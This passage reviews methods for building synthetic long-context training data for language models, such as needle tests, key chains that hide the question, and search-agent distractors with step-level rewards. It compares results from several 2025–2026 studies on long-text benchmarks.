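Zhu and colleagues also ran a small experiment on distractors using needle tests. Models trained on the needle sentence alone did worse when other text surrounded it. After training with only about 1,000 tokens of distracting text, a model scored above 90% on all four kinds of needle test at lengths of up to 32,000 tokens.

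Joining existing questions and answers takes even less work, since nobody has to write anything. In *Flora*, Chen, Tan and colleagues number a series of short, unrelated questions and then ask, for instance, for the answer to the one two places after question 1. The original data sets already contain the answers. They report that their models do better on long-text benchmarks than others of similar size, with only a slight loss on short tasks. Comparisons between different teams' models can't show how much of the advantage comes from the joining.

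### Questions hidden behind a chain of codes

A model that knows the question from the start can search for its keywords. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LoongRL*, made this harder by hiding the question in the input:

1. Take questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, and keep those that a larger model answers correctly in some of eight attempts but not in all.
2. Add documents from other questions until the input has about 16,000 tokens.
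3. Scatter pairs of random codes through the documents, so that each code leads to the next and the last one leads to the question.
4. Add further chains that lead to other questions.

In a shortened example with invented codes, an article about jazz might contain {A7: K2}, one about a university {K2: P9}, and one about an animator {P9: "Who was Milhouse named after?"}. The model gets only the starting code, A7, and has to follow the chain to the question, then answer it from the documents.

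Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on a mixture of these key-chain examples, ordinary long questions, needle tests and mathematics. For comparison, they replaced the key-chain examples with the same number of ordinary long questions. The first column of results below averages three tests from the same collections as the training questions. The other two columns show results on natural documents: stories and film scripts in NarrativeQA, and research papers in Qasper.

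| Training | Three assembled tests | NarrativeQA | Qasper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Ordinary long questions | 74.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| With key chains | 79.9 | 58.4 | 63.6 |

Key chains added 5.4 points on the assembled tests and 7.3 on average on the natural ones, so their benefit transferred fully. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the gain over the untrained model, because part of that gain probably comes from learning to reason at length before answering. The whole training also helped on longer texts. On NarrativeQA texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, at least twice the training length, the score rose from 42.4 to 57.2. On LongBench-v2, it rose from 31.2 to 36.2, and a model twice the size improved from 35.3 to 42.3.

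According to Wang and colleagues, models trained with key chains learn to plan, look up each fact, reason about it and check it again. Their example is not very convincing, however. The question was about the primary destination of the space missions that Gary Bennett worked on, which were Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses. The model trained with key chains answered "the Sun", which the researchers count as correct, and the other model answered "Jupiter". But only Ulysses had the Sun as its target, while Galileo went to Jupiter and Voyager to several planets. "The Sun" is the expected answer only because whoever wrote the question had the passage about Ulysses in mind.

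### Distractors that a search agent had opened

LoongRL's added documents come from other questions, so most are easy to dismiss. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for more confusing ones. They followed links between Wikipedia articles for eight steps and had a language model write a question that requires every step, with names, dates and places paraphrased so that a keyword search can't find the answer. A search agent, a model that can search for and open documents, then tried to answer it. For distractors, they preferred documents the agent had opened but not cited, followed by search results it had never opened. The inputs had up to 128,000 tokens.

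They also changed the reward, because a right answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was right. In one of their examples, a model correctly answered "Moroccan-Swedish" after taking the wrong song, "Love Game" instead of "Just Dance", at an earlier step. Their reward for a right answer is

r = 0.7 + 0.3·s

and a wrong answer earns nothing. Here s is the share of the intermediate people, places and things that the response names, divided by the highest share among the eight responses to the same question. If a right answer names four of eight and the best response names all eight, the reward is 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.85.

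Training Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, with a reward for the answer alone raised its average score on five tests from 53.3 to 53.7. When the reward also gave credit for the intermediate steps, the average rose to 59.0.

Lin and colleagues then kept the questions and the reward and changed only the distractors. AA-LCR, one of the five tests, has 100 expert-written questions about real documents that average 100,000 tokens.

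| Distractors | Share that mention a step of the solution | AA-LCR | LongBench-v2 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 33.2 | 41.7 | 53.3 |
| Random documents | 1% | 34.2 | 43.8 | 55.7 |
| Results of a single search | 15% | 34.2 | 43.9 | 56.7 |
| Agent's documents, chosen at random | 42% | 35.5 | 44.6 | 57.4 |
| Agent's documents, opened ones first | 50% | 41.8 | 44.1 | 59.0 |

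More confusing distractors gave a higher average each time. This fits the explanation that related distractors caused the disagreement between Xiong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. But the evidence from natural documents is mixed. On LongBench-v2, training with any of the four kinds of distractor gave about the same result, and on AA-LCR only the last kind clearly helped. The researchers also reported results for the best of the versions they saved during training, which probably exaggerates all the gains.

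Lin and colleagues also trained the same 4B model on LoongRL's data and saw no gain. *Beyond Reward Engineering* reports that training this model on the released LoongRL data raised its average score from 53.4 to 58.0. The two studies averaged scores over different tests, but their results also conflict on AA-LCR, where the score fell from 33.2 to 32.0 in the first study and rose from 35.3 to 41.0 in the second. The studies used different learning rates, rewards and limits on response length. With a 30B model, both found a gain of about 3 points. A single training run on a set of composites is therefore weak evidence of how good the data are.

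### Mixed tasks and real documents

Two recipes from 2026 try to cover more kinds of work with long texts. *Beyond Reward Engineering* combines about 14,000 examples from eight data sets, all with assembled inputs. They fall into three groups:

- **Retrieval.** The model has to find a sentence that shares no keywords with the question, such as one about salmon when the question asks about fish, or one particular conversation among many similar ones.
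- **Combining evidence.** This group includes key chains, questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and comparisons between several people or things.
- **Reasoning.** A language model rewrites a hard mathematics problem as a story in at least five pieces, and a program scatters the pieces through an unrelated document.

Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) instead prioritise real books, research papers, legal files and financial reports in *GoLongRL*. They warn that when short documents are joined and a question concerns only some of them, a model may learn to use paragraph boundaries or formatting introduced by the joining. Their 23,000 examples cover nine kinds of task, including ranking and summarising, each with its own reward.

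Both teams trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, as Lin and colleagues did, and all three tested it on LongBench-v2.

| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *LongTraceRL*, assembled | 41.7 | 44.1 |
| *Beyond Reward Engineering*, assembled | 40.6 | 47.6 |
| *GoLongRL*, mostly real documents | 40.2 | 45.5 |

Real documents show no clear advantage here, although the recipes also differ in tasks, rewards and amounts of data. Lv and colleagues report a larger gain across their six tests, from 53.0 to 62.2, but more than half of it comes from MRCR, which is an artificial test. The MRCR score barely changed with earlier versions of their data, then rose from 40.7 to 67.5 after they added examples aimed at the model's weaknesses. They did not train a model on the same questions with assembled documents in place of real ones, so their results can't show whether the artifacts they warn about do any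 harm.

*Beyond Reward Engineering* compares its three groups using short training runs on the same 4B model. DocFinQA consists of questions about long financial reports.

| Training data | AA-LCR | LongBench-v2 | DocFinQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 53.4 |
| Retrieval | 32.3 | 44.8 | 48.7 | 55.8 |
| Combining evidence | 35.0 | 42.8 | 48.9 | 56.4 |
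| Reasoning | 36.8 | 44.7 | 48.1 | 56.9 |
| All three | 37.3 | 44.6 | 49.5 | 57.6 |

The scattered mathematics problems helped slightly more on average than the questions that require evidence from several documents. On DocFinQA, the gain was 8 to 10 points regardless of the training data. This uniformity suggests that the gain probably comes from something all the runs share, such as learning to finish an answer within the length limit, rather than from practice with a particular kind of composite. Training on the mathematics problems without the surrounding documents would show whether the long inputs contributed anything, but the paper reports no such run.

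The recipe also improved AgentCPM-Explore, a web-searching model built on the same 4B model. Its inputs are natural because it reads pages that it finds while working on a task. After 50 steps of training on the mixture, its score rose from 66.1 to 70.9 on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and from 27 to 34 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.
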